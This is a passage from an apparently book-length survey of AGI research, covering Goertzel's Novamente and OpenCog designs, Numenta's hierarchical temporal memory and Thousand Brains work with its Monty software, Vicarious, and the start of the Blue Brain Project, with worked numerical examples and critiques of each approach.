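s(AC) = s(AB)·s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))·(s(C) − s(B)·s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Suppose A is the objects in a toy box, B is balls and C is things that roll. In the box, 80% of the objects are balls, so s(AB) = 0.8. Ninety percent of all balls roll, so s(BC) = 0.9. In the whole simulated world, 20% of objects are balls and 30% of objects roll, so s(B) = 0.2 and s(C) = 0.3.

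The first part of the formula covers the balls in the box. They make up 80% of the contents and 90% of them should roll, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second part covers the other 20%. Of every 1,000 objects in the world, 300 roll, and 180 of those are balls. The remaining 120 rolling objects are among the 800 that are not balls, so 15% of non-balls roll. This adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, for a total of 0.75.

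The calculation assumes that the balls in the box are typical balls and the other toys are typical non-balls. If somebody had thrown all the punctured balls into the box, the answer would be much too high. Goertzel calls this independence assumption crude, and PLN has another rule that treats each concept as a round region in a space of features. With the same figures, that rule gives 0.72. The version of NARS that Goertzel describes gives a frequency of 0.73.

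These answers are close because few non-balls roll. If 80% of all objects rolled, PLN's standard rule would give about 0.88. The other two answers would not change, because their rules don't use the overall share of objects that roll. Knowing how common things are can therefore improve a conclusion a great deal.

It also lets PLN use Bayes' rule to reverse a statement. If balls are 20% of all objects, 40% of all balls are in the box, and the box holds 10% of all objects, then the balls in the box are 8% of all objects, and 80% of the objects in the box are balls. PLN treats induction as a reversal of this kind followed by a deduction.

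The shares are hard to find. Goertzel asks whether "cat" or "hydrogen atom" is the more common term, and the answer depends on whether the context is a household or the universe. In most contexts, a system would have to estimate the shares by further inference. When it has almost no idea what they are, he argues, the standard deduction rule reduces to s(AB)·s(BC). The product of PLN's two numbers then equals that of NARS's two numbers. If both premises have a confidence of 0.9, for example, the product is 0.58 in either system. By this rough analysis, the choice between Wang's logic and probability theory matters most when a system knows a lot about how common things are.

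### Evolving programs and paying for attention

The second main algorithm, MOSES, evolves small programs and came from Moshe Looks's 2006 doctoral thesis at Washington University. Ordinary evolutionary search recombines and alters the best candidates largely at random, while MOSES also builds a statistical model of what the best candidates have in common and uses it to generate new ones. If nearly all the successful fetching programs pick up the ball before walking to the teacher, most new candidates will do the same, and the search can concentrate on the details that still vary. The model takes computing time to build, so the method is worthwhile only when good programs have features in common.

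The third algorithm decides which Atoms deserve memory and processing time. NARS does this with priorities, and Novamente was to use an artificial economy with two currencies. One represents short-term importance and governs which Atoms the system works on now. The other represents long-term importance and governs which Atoms stay in memory. The system updates an Atom's short-term balance in each cycle:

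new balance = old balance − rent + fee × number of uses + rewards

Suppose an Atom has a balance of 10, a rent of 2 and a fee of 3 (figures chosen for illustration). If the system uses it once in a cycle and there are no other rewards, its balance rises to 11. If the system doesn't use it, its balance falls to 8, and it reaches zero after five idle cycles. The system stops charging short-term rent when an Atom's balance falls below a set threshold, because an Atom deep in debt would take too long to become active again when circumstances changed. Long-term rent can also depend on how much memory an Atom occupies. When memory runs short, the system deletes the Atoms with the lowest long-term balances.

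An Atom can also pass currency to others that tend to be used shortly before it. Goals fund actions in a similar way, by issuing promises of currency. If the goal of playing fetch has 10 units, and success requires both getting the ball and delivering it, the two subgoals can claim at most 10 between them. If either of two methods could achieve the goal, each could be promised the full 10, and the first to claim it would receive it.

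Goertzel kept the two currencies separate because a fact such as the owner's name may be worth keeping for years but shouldn't get processing time at every moment. However, somebody has to set the many rents, fees and thresholds this arrangement needs, which had already been a problem at Webmind.

### Would the parts keep the search small?

In Nason's interview *Ben Goertzel* (2007), Goertzel says that each of Novamente's three main algorithms could in principle produce a thinking machine by itself, but would in practice need exponentially more computing power as problems became more complex. For example, a logic program that can choose among ten facts at every step has a million possible chains of six steps. Searching for programs has the same problem, because each added instruction multiplies the number of candidates.

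He expected the algorithms to prevent this by passing subproblems to one another. MOSES would help PLN discard unpromising lines of reasoning. Background knowledge from memory would help MOSES model which programs were succeeding, and the economy would direct both towards a small set of important Atoms.

If attention cut the ten facts at each step to three, there would be only 729 chains of six steps. The number would still grow exponentially, to more than half a million at twelve steps. Goertzel allowed for this when he said that the design avoids the explosion "except for very, very large and complex problems". A system that ignores seven facts out of ten may also ignore the one it needs. To choose well, it must already know something about the problem, and a system meant to handle unfamiliar problems often won't.

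When Goertzel described this cooperation, his team had not yet built much of it. *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* reports that MOSES was not fully integrated with PLN, that PLN had only crude methods for choosing its next inference, and that the economy was an incomplete prototype. The decisive test would have been to give PLN harder and harder problems, with and without the other two algorithms, and compare how fast the computing time grew. Goertzel offered Nason an argument instead, and said a 350-page manuscript explained the details but that he couldn't decide whether to publish it. A two-volume account of the later design appeared in 2014. The full system is not known to have passed such a test.

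### Simulated infants and virtual dogs

Goertzel's teaching plan drew on Jean Piaget, the psychologist who described child development as a series of stages. Novamente controlled a small humanoid figure in AGISim, a simulated 3D world, and a person taught it through a second figure. The exercises included fetch, tag, naming objects and finding hidden ones. The system was meant to learn without "cheating", with all its instruction coming from the teacher's behaviour in the simulation.

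One exercise was Piaget's A-not-B task, which tests whether an infant understands that a hidden object still exists and where it is. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in place A and lets the infant find it. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. Many infants under a year old still reach for A.

Goertzel reports that Novamente could do the exercises "in various cases" and conjectures that it would come to do them reliably. He gives no success rates. He says the team would have to add more of the design, above all the economy, for Novamente to get beyond the level of an infant.

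Another experiment came closer to testing the central idea, because it passed knowledge from one algorithm to another. MOSES learned from the positions of objects in AGISim that if X is near Y and Y is near Z, then X is near Z. The team then typed in sentences about countries, including statements that China is near Korea and somewhat near Pakistan. PLN applied the rule and concluded that Korea is slightly near Pakistan.

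This was real transfer from a simulated room to geography, using the shared network. But the team had added a separate parser to turn the English sentences into Atoms, so the system had not learned to read them. The rule is only roughly true, since applying it enough times would make every country near every other, unless the probabilities fell quickly with each step. MOSES also finished its work before PLN began, which is much easier than having each guide the other's search.

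Most of *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* concerns a game that Novamente had not played. In the game, figures take turns hiding eggs while the others look for them. A good player would learn that short figures can't hide eggs on high shelves and that some players reuse their hiding places. Goertzel admits that sceptics may read this part as "a kind of highly technical science fiction". He considers such exercises necessary because the designers have to imagine how the whole system will behave before they settle the details of its parts.

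He hoped the games would give the system a sense of self. It would explain its past actions by forming a model of what kind of agent it was, use that model to choose new actions, and then explain those. After many rounds, he thought, the model would become stable, as a child's self-image does. He acknowledged that this would be difficult to validate scientifically.

The paper contains a good test of learning. A system that has mastered the egg hunt should learn hide-and-seek faster than an otherwise similar system that hasn't. The test would show whether the system had learned something about hiding and seeking or only tricks for finding eggs, and researchers could use it without agreeing on what intelligence is. The BICA researchers discussed a similar test with video games.

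In 2007 the company turned to online worlds, where it could sell virtual animals and find teachers for them. Proulx (2007) summarises an article in which Goertzel proposed talking parrots for Second Life that would learn language from thousands of players. The essay *Post-Embodied AI* describes the wider plan, which combined a simple simulated body with teaching in English and ready-made formal knowledge.

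The team's animals were simpler, and the best known were dogs. A player could teach a dog a trick by demonstrating it, rewarding good attempts and correcting bad ones. This gave the software a clear task and an immediate score, which suits a search for short programs. The tricks required much less logical reasoning, and learning to sit or fetch is much easier than learning to talk. Goertzel expected systems taught in this way to understand language better than statistical programs could, because they would connect words with experience. Language models have since become fluent without a body or this kind of teaching, so neither is necessary for using language well, though both may help with understanding it.

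### Contracts, parts and money

Until Novamente switched to virtual agents, it paid its staff through what Goertzel called "an unholy variety of software consulting gigs". The biology work began within months of Webmind's collapse, when Goertzel's *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001) presented a plan for about a dozen former Webmind employees to sell software that analysed which genes were active in a sample. Goertzel and Pennachin's *The Novamente Artificial Intelligence Engine* (2007) reports that customers were using an early version of the system on genetic and protein data and on texts about national security. A speaker's biography, *Ben Goertzel* (2008), lists past and current clients including the US Centers for Disease Control, a hospital of the National Institutes of Health, the defence company Northrop Grumman and the virtual-worlds company Electric Sheep. By then Novamente had more than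 20 staff.

Goertzel and Pennachin regarded this work as an advantage because it tested each stage of the system on real problems. It did test the components, but satisfied customers were no better evidence of general learning than at Adaptive A.I. The contracts also took time away from research. In 2002 the team was already split between what Goertzel called "Real AI" and data-mining products, much as Voss's engineers were later drawn into call-centre work.

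The main objection to Novamente is that it had many parts and no decisive test, which made failure hard to interpret. Webmind's engine may have disappointed because of its settings or its speed, and Novamente may have stayed at the level of an infant because of the missing economy. Each explanation was plausible, but almost no result can refute a design that always has an unfinished part. Outsiders could not check the design either. Goertzel wrote in 2002 that none of them knew enough to assess it, and anyone who wanted to join the project had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the design.

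Goertzel concedes part of the objection in his 2014 survey of the field. He writes that human-level AGI may be fairly easy to recognise, for instance in a robot that graduates from school, but that measures of partial progress are "controversial and problematic". If the abilities of a mind emerge only when all the parts work together, an incomplete system may score badly even though it is on the right path. That may be true, but it gives an investor no way to tell a promising system from a hopeless one. Goertzel's own comparison of egg hunting with hide-and-seek would have been a fair measure of partial progress.

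His other reply is that the project lacked money. In 2002 he thought that another five to ten excellent people could finish the remaining work in one or two years instead of three to five. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) quotes his joke that if he had thought of turning his early ideas about decentralised computing into a currency, as the inventor of Bitcoin did, his project would be far better funded. Novamente never had anything like the resources of a large laboratory, and its staff spent years working on other people's problems.

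But lack of money does not explain why Webmind, which at times had up to 45 people on its AI team, produced an engine too slow to teach. Goertzel told Nason in 2007 that most earlier AGI projects had failed "for purely conceptual reasons" rather than for lack of hardware or funding. If that is a fair standard for other people's projects, it also applies to his. With more money the team might have completed the design, but even a small team could have measured whether two of its algorithms searched better together than separately.

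### From OpenCog to Hyperon

In 2002 Goertzel refused to release Novamente's code because he thought investors would dislike the move and running an open project would take too much time. By late 2007 he was planning to publish some of the core algorithms. The result, OpenCog, appeared in January 2008 and let outsiders inspect the network, PLN and MOSES. It had early support from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, though Goertzel and the institute later disagreed about how dangerous such work was. From 2013 the project also supplied software to Hanson Robotics, a maker of humanlike robots.

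The website Reducing Suffering, in a short survey of AI projects, calls OpenCog one of the more impressive it had found, because its programmers were building a robust product and not just something good enough for academic papers. But it calls the proposed timeline for reaching AGI "absurdly optimistic" and raises the possibility that the team meant something unusual by "AGI".

In 2017 OpenCog became a founding member of SingularityNET, a network where AI programs with different owners can sell services to one another, with payment through a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. Goertzel had wanted decentralised control since the 1990s, partly to prevent organisations with narrow goals from controlling early AGI. SingularityNET raised money by selling digital tokens, and demand far exceeded supply. Lack of money is therefore a better explanation for the slow progress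 before 2017 than for what came after, though it is unclear how much of the money reached the AGI work.

By 2021 part of the OpenCog community was writing a new version, Hyperon, while others kept using the old code, now known as OpenCog Classic. Hyperon was meant to run on much larger networks and to be easier to use. It keeps the shared network of Atoms and adds a programming language called MeTTa. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) explains that a MeTTa program is itself a piece of the network, so the system can examine and change its own procedures with the same operations it uses on its knowledge. In Novamente, procedures had a separate language and needed translation.

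Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human-level AGI would not come from language models "or anything centered on these", because their structure is too simple. A year later Goertzel criticised language models for glaring failures of logic, but newer models have made that criticism largely outdated. The 2023 overview describes Hyperon as a work in progress, with a tentative roadmap and early demonstrations still to come.

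By 2026 Goertzel's successive teams had produced usable reasoning and program-learning software, virtual animals that learned tricks, and data analysis tools used by paying customers. No version was known to have combined its parts into a system that could learn broadly on its own, or to have shown that learning the egg hunt made hide-and-seek easier.

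## Numenta: copying the principles of the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins thought that the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, uses the same algorithm everywhere, whereas Goertzel expected a mind to need several. Hawkins had co-founded the handheld computer maker Palm, and in 2002 he set up a research institute in California to study the neocortex. In 2005 he founded Numenta to turn his theory into software. He wanted the software to leave out most of the biology that Blue Brain set out to reproduce.

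### One procedure everywhere

Hawkins and the journalist Sandra Blakeslee set out the theory in *On Intelligence* (2004). It starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the neocortex has similar layers and wiring throughout, including in the regions for sight, hearing, touch and language. Mountcastle suggested that these regions all do the same thing, and that the visual region handles sight only because its input comes from the eyes. Experiments on young ferrets gave this some support. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part came to respond to light much as the visual region does.

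Hawkins's own proposal was that the procedure shared by every region is to remember sequences and use them to predict what comes next. If someone moved the handle on your front door by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even though you had not been thinking about handles. Hawkins inferred that the brain is always predicting what each sense will report and draws attention to whatever doesn't fit. The regions form a hierarchy, and higher ones predict over longer stretches of time. With a familiar song, a low region might predict the next sound, a higher one the next word and a still higher one the next verse.

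He also argued that the brain mostly remembers answers and calculates very little. A person can tell within half a second whether a photograph shows a cat. A nerve cell needs about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so there is time for only about 100 steps in a row, far too few for an ordinary program to do the same task. This rules out a long chain of calculations, but not a short chain in which millions of calculations happen at once. Some deep-learning networks recognise cats with fewer than 20 layers, without looking up remembered sequences.

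Mountcastle's idea was a reasonable guess, but similar anatomy alone could not confirm it either. Memory chips look alike whatever they store, and two regions with the same wiring might still do different things because of different experience or small differences in their cells.

### The company

Hawkins founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, Palm's former chief executive, and Dileep George, a doctoral student in electrical engineering at Stanford. Private investors, including the founders, funded the company, so it could spend years on research without the consulting jobs that Novamente relied on for income.

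In 2007 Numenta gave outside developers a free research version of its software, hoping they would find uses its staff had not thought of. It made a later version open source in 2013. Unlike Voss, who kept his engine private, Numenta let people with no stake in the company test its method, and several did, with mixed results.

### The first generation: a tree of nodes

*On Intelligence* had no mathematics. George noticed that he could express its theory in terms of probability, and *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) describes the result, called hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). It was a tree of identical units, or nodes. In a typical network for 32-by-32-pixel pictures, 64 nodes at the bottom each covered a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. Sixteen nodes above them each combined the outputs of four bottom nodes, and a single node at the top identified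 the object.

A node learned in two stages. It first stored the patterns that appeared in its patch, then grouped those that tended to follow one another. If a vertical line drifts across the patch, for example, it appears on the left, then in the middle, then on the right. These three patterns have no pixels in common, but the node groups them because they occur in quick succession. It can then output "vertical line" to the node above wherever the line appears in the patch. The node can learn this without labels because objects usually move smoothly, so successive patterns are often produced by the same object. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Invariant Pattern Recognition in the Visual Cortex*, an earlier account of the same approach, describes this as learning how patterns change when objects move.

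Nodes higher up stored combinations of their children's groups. Take a node with two children, and say that the left child's evidence gives "vertical" a weight of 0.8 and "horizontal" 0.2, while the right child's gives "vertical" 0.3 and "horizontal" 0.7. The node multiplies the weights to score each combination it has stored:

| Stored combination (left, right) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
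| Vertical, horizontal | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Vertical, vertical | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Horizontal, vertical | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |

The first combination fits best, but the node also receives expectations from above. Suppose the top of the tree starts to assign a higher probability to an object with two vertical lines, which makes the second combination three times as likely beforehand as the first. The second combination's score then rises to 0.72, overtaking the first. The node sends its right child a signal that a vertical line is likely, which can settle a blurred patch that the child could not identify from its own input. The full method also uses the order in which the combinations appear.

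George and Hawkins report that such networks recognised grey-scale pictures, identified speakers by voice and learned a model of recorded human movement. They also used feedback from higher levels to reproduce an illusion in which people see the edges of a shape that isn't drawn. The result demonstrated well that the feedback worked, but it is weak evidence that the brain uses this model, because other models with feedback might reproduce the illusion too.

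The small pictures were far easier than photographs, on which the method never became a serious competitor. A node could not store every pattern in real data, so it kept a random selection, and George and Hawkins had found no good rule for how many to keep. In the version they describe, a node also finished learning before it started recognising, whereas a brain does both at once.

### The second generation: sparse codes

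From about 2009, Numenta replaced the nodes with layers of simulated cells and stopped using explicit probabilities. The new version represents each input as a sparse code, a pattern in which only a few of the many cells are active.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose 5 of 100 cells are active at a time, and a detector has learned one particular code. The detector counts the code as present if at least 3 of its 5 cells are active, so it still recognizes the code when noise silences any 2 of them. This low threshold could also make it respond to the wrong codes. Of the 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 cells from 100, 44,650 share exactly 3 cells with the learned code, 475 share 4, and 1 is the code itself. The total is 45,126, so a random code would trigger the detector about 6 times in 10,000.

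If 50 of the 100 cells were active and the detector again accepted a 60% match, a random code would pass about 4% of the time, some 60 times as often as with the sparser code. False matches are much rarer in larger layers. Numenta typically used 2,048 units with 40 active, and two random codes of that size will practically never share even 20. Similar inputs are meant to share cells, so the overlap between two codes also indicates how similar their meanings are.

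The cells also have to remember sequences. Numenta arranged them in small columns, and each input activates a particular set of columns. The preceding inputs determine which cell fires within each column. If the system has learned the sequences A-B-C and X-B-Y, the letter B activates the same columns in both but different cells within them, so the system can predict C in the first case and Y in the second. With five active columns of four cells each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to represent the same B in different contexts.

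*Thai Word Segmentation with a Brain-Inspired Sparse Distributed Representations Learning Memory* explains that each cell has two kinds of connection. One brings in the input, and the other comes from neighbouring cells and lets the cell predict that it is about to become active. Cells that are active together strengthen their connections, so learning is continuous and needs no labelled examples. In *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, Goria (2026) writes that an expected input activates only the cells that predicted it, while an unexpected one activates every cell in its columns. The system then represents all the known contexts for that input and can work out which one it is in.

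This generation still had "hierarchical" in its name, but Numenta's own applications mostly used a single layer of columns. The song example from *On Intelligence*, with its sounds, words and verses, needs several layers.

### Anomalies, taxis and tests by outsiders

A system that makes predictions can also detect anomalies. The simplest measure is the share of active columns in which no cell had been predicted to fire. This score is 0.2 if the system predicted 4 of 5 active columns, and 1 if it predicted none. Numenta sold software that monitored computer servers this way, and anomaly detection became HTM's main practical use. HTM was also used outside Numenta. *Anomalous Behavior Detection Framework Using HTM-Based Semantic Folding Technique* applies it to a related task. *NeoSLAM*, a robot navigation system, also builds on HTM, and its description lists continual learning among HTM's key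 properties.

In 2015 the company published the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a set of 58 streams of data such as server loads and the number of taxi passengers in New York. A detector earns more points for a warning that comes early and loses points for false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. Numenta's detector scored about 70, an outside entrant's scored 69.9, a method from Twitter scored 47, and random guessing scored 11.

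This was a respectable result, but Numenta had designed both the test and the winning detector. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later criticised the labels in this and several other popular collections. In the taxi data, for instance, the labels mark only five unusual events, so a detector loses points for correctly flagging other days that look just as strange.

In Numenta's own comparison, HTM predicted sequences about as well as LSTM, the standard neural network for such data at the time. Jakob Struye and Steven Latré of the University of Antwerp then tested both methods with more data and more careful tuning. LSTM and a related network beat HTM by more than 30% in some cases and ran faster. HTM also needed a time stamp on each value to pick up daily and weekly patterns, which LSTM found from the values alone. These results are particularly damaging because, according to the theory, the neocortex's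 purpose is to remember sequences.

### Two lines of criticism

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, said in 2014 that Hawkins had the right intuition about hierarchy and prediction but had greatly underestimated the difficulty of turning it into a working method. As far as LeCun could tell, HTM had come nowhere near the best results on any serious task. By then, deep networks dominated the standard tests of image and speech recognition.

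Defenders of HTM replied that those tests suited deep learning because they typically let a system train on a fixed set of labelled examples any number of times and then stop learning, whereas an animal sees each moment once and never stops learning. That is a fair point about image tests, but it doesn't apply to the Antwerp results, where the data came as a stream and the task depended entirely on sequence.

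The other line of criticism concerned the brain. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of work on columns in the neocortex and called the column "a structure without a function". Nobody had shown what columns were for, and they were hard to find in some animals that seemed to manage without them. If columns have no function, an algorithm built around them may be copying an accident of development. Bennett (2020), in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, accepts repeating columns but says that neither HTM nor its main rivals had explained how the circuits learn sequences with delays between the items, how columns coordinate on precise timescales, or how attention changes what the senses pass on.

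Hawkins could answer that an incomplete theory may still be on the right path, and he kept revising his. But a flexible theory of the brain is a risky basis for engineering. As with Novamente, a bad result is hard to interpret because the neuroscience may be wrong, the copy may be poor, or an essential piece may be missing.

Some ideas in *On Intelligence* have held up much better than Numenta's software. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and much the same kind of network now handles pictures and sound. This supports Hawkins's belief that prediction is a powerful way to learn and that one procedure can serve many senses. It does little to support his account of the neocortex, because these networks learn by methods that he considered unlike the brain's. Numenta later sold ways of using sparse codes to make ordinary deep networks run faster.

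### Vicarious

George left in 2010 to found Vicarious with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, counts HTM as an AGI project and says that Vicarious took over part of it. That part was roughly the first generation of HTM, in which probabilities passed up and down a hierarchy. Vicarious's investors included Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk.

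Its best-known result was on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from programs. The company announced in 2013 that it could read them and published the method in *Science* in 2017. Its network solved 66.6% of the tests from reCAPTCHA, the most widely used type. A test was usually considered broken if a program could solve it 1% of the time. The network represented a letter's outline separately from its surface, and used feedback to assign lines to the right letters when letters overlapped. A deep network built for the same job needed a training set roughly 50,000 times as large.

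This is perhaps the best evidence that the early ideas had some merit. But reading letters is a narrow task, and the designers had built in a good deal of knowledge about outlines and surfaces. Vicarious later turned to industrial robots, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022.

### A thousand brains

Meanwhile, Hawkins changed his mind about what a column does. In his first theory, as in most models of vision, low regions detect simple features and only the top of the hierarchy recognises a whole object. In the Thousand Brains Theory, every column learns complete models of objects. His group developed this theory from about 2016, and he presented it in a 2021 book.

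The change came from thinking about movement. A fingertip on a coffee cup feels only a small patch of it, and what it will feel next depends on where it is on the cup and which way it moves. To predict the next sensation, the column connected to that fingertip must track the fingertip's location on the cup. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) explains that columns do this with cells similar to grid cells, which track an animal's position in a room. The column stores each feature together with its location in a frame of reference attached to the object. After enough movements, it has a model of the whole cup.

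Thousands of columns may have a model of the same cup, which gives the theory its name. They compare their guesses over long-range connections, a process Hawkins calls voting. A person may have to move one finger several times to recognise a cup, but can often recognise it immediately by touching it with five fingers at once.

Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the theory had left out several things, including the connections up and down the hierarchy and through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the neocortex. They now propose that the thalamus rotates incoming signals to match the orientation of the stored model, and that the hierarchical connections learn how objects contain other objects, such as a logo on a cup. The cup and the logo are both whole objects with their own models. These proposals lead to predictions, but experiments have not yet settled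 whether the proposals are correct.

### How Monty recognises a mug

The theory also led to the Thousand Brains Project, whose new software is called Monty, after Mountcastle. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the project's aim as an "alternative, complementary form" of AI. Numenta made the project an independent non-profit in January 2025, with the neuroscientist Viviane Clay as its director.

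Monty moves a small simulated sensor over an object. Each of its learning modules, the counterparts of columns, holds a list of hypotheses about which object it is, how the object is oriented and where the sensor is on it. If the sensor is on a curved wall, hypotheses about both a mug and a soup can gain evidence. The sensor then moves five centimetres to the side. One hypothesis about the mug predicts a handle there, while every hypothesis about the can predicts more wall. If the sensor finds a handle, that mug hypothesis gains evidence and the can hypotheses lose it. Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others, or after a set number of steps.

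Monty can also choose how to move its sensor. It compares its two best hypotheses and moves the sensor to where they differ most. If the hypotheses are a mug and a can, the sensor goes to where the mug's handle should be.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, published the first measurements. They used simulated versions of 77 household objects, which Monty had seen from 14 angles each, and made the test harder in stages:

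| Condition | Correct object | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise in the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is the most impressive, since people find several of these objects hard to tell apart without their colours. The result follows from Monty's design, which lets a mismatch in shape, but not in colour, count against a hypothesis. Blue paint therefore removes useful information without steering Monty towards the wrong object.

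Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with a vision transformer, a standard deep network for images. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly from new angles, and a transformer trained from scratch identified about 30%. A transformer pretrained on 14 million other images was about as good as Monty at naming objects, but worse at judging their orientation. When the systems learned the objects one at a time, the transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones, while Monty forgot very little. Training the pretrained transformer, including its pretraining, took about 528 million times as much computation as training Monty.

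That last figure is too favourable to Monty, because the transformer's earlier training covered more than 21,000 categories and can serve any number of later tasks, while Monty learned 77 objects. The forgetting test did not allow the usual remedy of mixing some old examples in with the new ones. Monty avoids forgetting partly because it stores each object separately, so the computation needed to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number it knows. This hardly matters with 77 objects, but a person knows many thousands. Leadholm and colleagues expect merging models and sharing parts between them to reduce the problem.

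The tests do show that the design learns quickly from little data, which neither generation of HTM had shown so clearly. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that much is missing. The objects didn't move and had no separately learned parts, and Monty could sense its surroundings but not change them.

### Outside tests and the work of 2026

In 2026 Stefano Goria, an outsider who founded a company that develops robot sensing, checked some of these results by moving Monty to a different simulator. Monty recognised the 77 objects in 220 of 231 presentations (95%) in familiar orientations, and in 201 or 202 of 231 (87%) with new orientations and noise. Both rates are a little below the project's own figures.

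Goria then gave Monty four boxes that looked identical but had a weight hidden in different places. Monty scored 25%, the same as guessing, because it had no way to use an object's motion. Goria added the laws of motion to Monty's hypotheses, so that each one also predicted how the box would tumble when thrown. After three throws, the new version identified 79% of the boxes. A separate physics program got 68% when it read Monty's list of hypotheses only once, and 84% when it read the list again after every throw. The difference between 84% and 79% could easily be chance. The separate program therefore did as well as the combined version when it exchanged information with Monty often enough, which bears on Goertzel's belief that the parts of a mind have to be designed together.

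*On Intelligence* had made sequences central, and *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out that Monty discards the order of its observations. It proposes a version that would keep the order, arguing that tracing a mug's handle from left to right is part of how one knows it is a handle. That seems doubtful for a mug, which is the same object whichever way the finger moves, and ignoring the order lets Monty explore along paths it has never taken. But order is essential to a melody or a dance step, and a system that discards it could not tell a tune from the same notes shuffled.

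The Thousand Brains Project has started to take Monty out of simulation. Its *Robot Hackathon Presentations and Results* describes a robot that two members built from LEGO and two hobbyist computers in May 2025. The robot's sensors moved up and down a tower while Monty turned the object on a platform. The project's quarterly review *2026/04* (2026) reports progress on objects made of other objects and on software for ultrasound, along with 197 changes to the main program in three months. This work is useful but at an early stage, and Monty is still mainly a program for recognising things.

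Hawkins also argues that people think about mathematics and society with the same frames of reference they use for cups, moving through ideas much as a finger moves over a surface. The project would have to show Monty learning something abstract in this way before its results with mugs and cans counted as progress towards general intelligence.

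## Blue Brain: simulating brain tissue cell by cell

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL in Lausanne, wanted to include as much of the brain's biology as a supercomputer could handle, whereas Numenta kept only a few principles of the neocortex. His institute and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project on 1 July 2005 with one of IBM's new Blue Gene machines. They planned a brain simulation, a computer model of nerve cells and their connections that reproduces the activity of brain tissue.

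Their first target was a column of neocortex from a two-week-old rat. It was about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres high, and they expected it to contain about 10,000 nerve cells, or neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, 8.6 million times as many.

Markram (2006) gives practical reasons for choosing this tissue. Neurons are easiest to see in rats of that age, and his laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of them. Mouse neurons were too small for some of the recordings. Anatomists knew the cat's visual cortex better, but nobody had measured the properties of its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

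Many simulations treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Markram objected that there are always many ways to engineer a function, so a simplified network could behave like brain tissue without working the same way. He wanted to measure the parts, assemble them and see what the whole did.

### From brain slices to a virtual column

The team published its full method ten years after the launch. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, describe roughly these steps:

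1. **Record and classify.** They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of living rat brain and stained them. The stain was clear enough to classify 2,052 by shape, which gave 55 types. Electrical tests on more than 3,900 neurons revealed 11 firing patterns. Combining shape and firing pattern gave 207 types.
2. **Rebuild the shapes.** They traced 1,009 neurons in three dimensions. Slicing had cut off some branches, so software repaired them. It then made extra neurons by slightly changing the angles and lengths of the branches.
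3. **Add the electricity.** They divided each neuron into short compartments and gave these ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. A search program looked for the channel densities that best reproduced the recorded firing. About 40% of the resulting neurons passed a further test with new stimuli.
4. **Fill the volume.** Software placed the neurons layer by layer, in the proportions found in real tissue.
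5. **Connect them.** Software found about 638 million places where the output branch of one neuron came close enough to touch the input branch of another. It then removed about 94% of these by rule, so that the number and spacing of the remaining synapses matched measurements.
6. **Set the synapses.** Each synapse got a strength and a pattern of change under repeated use, based on recordings from pairs of neurons where these existed.
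7. **Run and compare.** They ran the model on a supercomputer and compared its activity with that of living tissue.

In the 2006 design, each of Blue Gene's 8,192 processors simulated about one neuron, and messages between processors represented the signals that travel along nerve fibres. Fitting the ion channels of all 10,000 neurons would have taken about 10,000 days with the old methods, but Markram expected the supercomputer to do it in one day. Finding the points of contact between neurons needed more computing than running the finished column.

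### What the computer calculates

The equations for the compartments come from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who published them in 1952. A compartment is short enough for its voltage to be nearly the same throughout. In simplified form, the voltage V changes like this:

C · dV/dt = g_Na · (E_Na − V) + g_K · (E_K − V) + I

C is the charge the membrane holds per volt. The conductances g_Na and g_K measure how easily sodium and potassium ions pass through the open channels, and E_Na and E_K are the voltages at which each flow would stop. I stands for all other currents, including those from synapses and neighbouring compartments.

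If I is zero, the voltage moves towards an average of E_Na and E_K, weighted by the two conductances. With E_Na at +50 millivolts and E_K at −90, the average is about −77 millivolts when potassium passes ten times as easily as sodium. If sodium channels then open until sodium passes four times as easily as potassium, the average jumps to +22.

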